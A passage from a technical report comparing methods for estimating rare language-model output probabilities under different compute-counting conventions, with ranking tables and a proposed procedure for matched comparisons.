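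The plateau result also needs repeating with corrected code. In a footnote, Wu and Hilton mention minor bugs in the direction search and say they didn't expect any effect on the results, but Parulekar and Liu's fix improved QLD. The size of the improvement on the 2024 scale and the level at which the corrected QLD flattens out are both unknown.

The plateau also gives a rough crossing point between QLD and naive Monte Carlo. On the 1-layer model, naive sampling would need about 10 times the published budget to match QLD's loss of 1.70 and about 20 times to match ITGIS's 1.37 (computed here, with the same assumptions as for shared samples). If QLD levels off between those two losses, naive sampling overtakes it between 650,000 and 1.3 million forward passes. QLD is therefore useful on small budgets, but someone who can run a few million passes would do better on average with naive sampling.

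The error of GA-AMLS is also mostly bias. When Parulekar and Liu repeated each estimate five times, variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error, for both GA-AMLS and QLD. The rest came from differences between targets. If the variation between runs is inversely proportional to the number of particles, reducing the particles in GA-AMLS from 2,000 to 200 would use a tenth of the compute and increase the total variance by at most 11% (computed here). Using so few particles might add some bias, so this needs a test. But the published GA-AMLS runs probably used much more compute than their accuracy required.

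### Small leads

On the 2-layer model, MHIS has a loss of 1.653 and ITGIS has a loss of 1.696. But MHIS processed 1.5 times as many inputs, so its lower loss doesn't show that it is better at equal compute. The lead would disappear if MHIS's loss rose by just 2.6% without the extra inputs.

The lead is doubtful even apart from the difference in inputs. Each sampler does better on four of the eight input distributions, often by a wide margin. The average difference is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.26 across the distributions (computed here). ITGIS is slightly ahead, at 443 to 453, on Parulekar and Liu's near-symmetric score, which doesn't use a fitted curve.

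On the 1-layer model, ITGIS's lead over MHIS (a loss of 1.37 against 1.55) is more likely to survive a change of convention because ITGIS used fewer inputs. If MHIS stores its earlier results, both samplers need one forward and one backward pass per input, so MHIS uses 1.5 times as much compute whatever the value of b. Equalizing the budgets could only help ITGIS. The lead is still uncertain because the difference of 0.18 has a standard error of 0.23 across distributions. On the 4-layer model, MHIS leads by 0.44 with a standard error of 0.28, and its loss would have to rise by 30% to erase that lead (computed here). MHIS might well stay ahead with a third fewer inputs, but nobody has tested this.

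A single distribution can also make two methods' averages look close. Under the near-symmetric score on the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD have similar average losses of 50.8 and 53.7. On *hex*, their losses are 273 and 66, and without *hex* their averages are 19 and 52 (computed here). The ranking also depends on the choice of targets. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, especially on the 2-layer model.

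### The favored method under each convention

The table below applies the main counting conventions to the 1-layer model, using the 2024 losses with the fitted curve. It leaves out GA-AMLS, which has no published losses on that scale. "Arithmetic" means the result follows from published losses and the calculations in this report, without a new experiment.

| Convention | How the budgets are matched | Favored method | Basis |
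|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 2^16 for each target | ITGIS | Published losses |
| Forward-equivalents | QLD gets as much as ITGIS used | ITGIS | Published, but in words only |
| Forward-equivalents | ITGIS cut to 2^16 | ITGIS or QLD | Untested |
| FLOPs from scratch, one target | ITGIS cut to QLD's total | ITGIS or QLD | Untested |
| Pooled over 256 targets | 2^16 model calls in total | QLD | Arithmetic |
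| Pooled over 256 targets | ITGIS's total of 2^24 model calls | Naive Monte Carlo | Arithmetic |
| Whole vocabulary | ITGIS's total of 3.2 billion model calls | Naive Monte Carlo | Arithmetic |
| Tuning included, 256 targets | ITGIS's total, with separate samples for each target | ITGIS, narrowly if b = 2 | Arithmetic |
| Tuning included, one target | ITGIS's total | Naive Monte Carlo | Arithmetic |

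The first row holds even though MHIS exceeded its budget, because ITGIS stayed within 65,536 calls and beat QLD on all three models. In the fourth row, QLD's total includes its work on stored activations, which would leave ITGIS with about 42,000 inputs at b = 1 or 28,000 at b = 2 (computed here). ITGIS loses fewer inputs than in the third row, so it is more likely to still beat QLD.

In the tuning rows, the temperature trials use the full budget. With 256 targets, ITGIS then costs 9 nominal budgets per target at b = 1 and 13.5 at b = 2. Naive sampling needs about 20 to match it, so ITGIS still does better in both cases. MHIS costs 13.5 budgets at b = 1, about what naive sampling needs to match its loss of 1.55. At b = 2, MHIS costs about 20, and naive sampling would probably do better. For a single target, ITGIS costs at least 901 budgets, far more than naive sampling needs to match it on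 average. Even so, naive sampling would usually miss a target with probability 10^-9.

Even when the compute counted for each method is fixed, the better method can depend on the score. In the earlier comparison with shared samples on the 2-layer model, QLD beat naive Monte Carlo under the near-symmetric score when both used as much compute as 2.5 million forward passes. Under the Itakura–Saito loss with a well-fitted curve, naive Monte Carlo would win, with a loss of about 1 (computed here) against QLD's published 2.09, because the curve replaces naive Monte Carlo's many zero estimates with a sensible guess.

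### A procedure for a matched comparison

1. **Fix the task and the number of targets.** Decide whether methods may share samples among targets, and allow it for every method that can do so.

2. **Choose the unit before seeing the results.** Forward-equivalents suit most comparisons of methods that run the model. FLOPs are better when a method does a lot of work on stored activations or when the vocabulary is large for the model. If waiting time is the real limit, time every method on the same machine.

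3. **List every cost, including the zeros.** The list should cover forward and backward passes, burn-in, work on activations, judging, tuning, calibration and any reference probabilities used to adjust the estimates. Keep one-time costs separate from those that recur for each target.

4. **Plot error against compute.** Run each method at several budgets and use logarithmic axes. The squared error of an unbiased method should fall along a straight line with a slope of −1, while a biased method's curve flattens. Tripling the cost per sample slides the whole curve to the right by the same distance. If the winner's curve can slide that far and still be below its rival's at the budget of interest, the ranking survives. A one-time cost shifts the low-budget end of the curve furthest.

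5. **Repeat the comparison under the convention least kind to the preferred method.** For an importance sampler, that means counting backward passes at b = 2, including tuning, and letting its rivals share samples. For QLD, it means one target at a time, with b = 1 for the samplers and the full cost of QLD's own arithmetic. If the preferred method loses, report the point at which the order changes.

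6. **Report raw counts.** Readers can then convert them to whatever unit fits their own software and task.

The fourth step would take little extra work for ITGIS, because a program that saves the running average of the estimates after every batch also records the results for all smaller budgets. The values after batches 128 and 85 would fill in the third row of the table for b = 1 and b = 2. The temperatures were tuned for longer runs, so a short run with its own tuning might do somewhat better. At the published 72 seconds per target, a full run over all 1,951 targets of the 2-layer model would take about 39 hours (computed here). For MHIS, saving each walk's logits and hits would let the researcher try different run lengths and burn-ins without running the model again.

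For the 2024 comparison, the raw counts for one input distribution on the 2-layer model would look like this:

| Count | ITGIS | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes shared by all targets | 0 | 65,536 |
| Forward passes per target | 65,536 | 0 |
| Backward passes per target | 65,536 | 0 |
| FLOPs on stored activations per target | 0 | 3.34 × 10^12 |
| Tuning runs | 900, of unstated length | 0 |
| Reference probabilities used to fit the curve for each target | 255 | 255 |

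The last row would be lower for *hex*, which had fewer targets. The table fits in an appendix, and a reader could use it to work out the budget under most of the conventions above.

Alongside their efficiency ratios, Yang and colleagues plot the number of texts each method needed, which lets readers account for compute that the ratios omit. For ten events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, at one accuracy threshold, their trained sampler needed about 1,103 texts and naive Monte Carlo needed 92 million. The ratio is about 84,000, but it covers sampling alone. If training the sampler took as much compute as generating 100,000 texts, the advantage for a single event would fall to about 900 (computed here, with an invented amount of training compute). The ratio alone isn't enough to make this correction, because 10 texts against 840,000 would give the same ratio, and the same training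 compute would then reduce the advantage to about 8.
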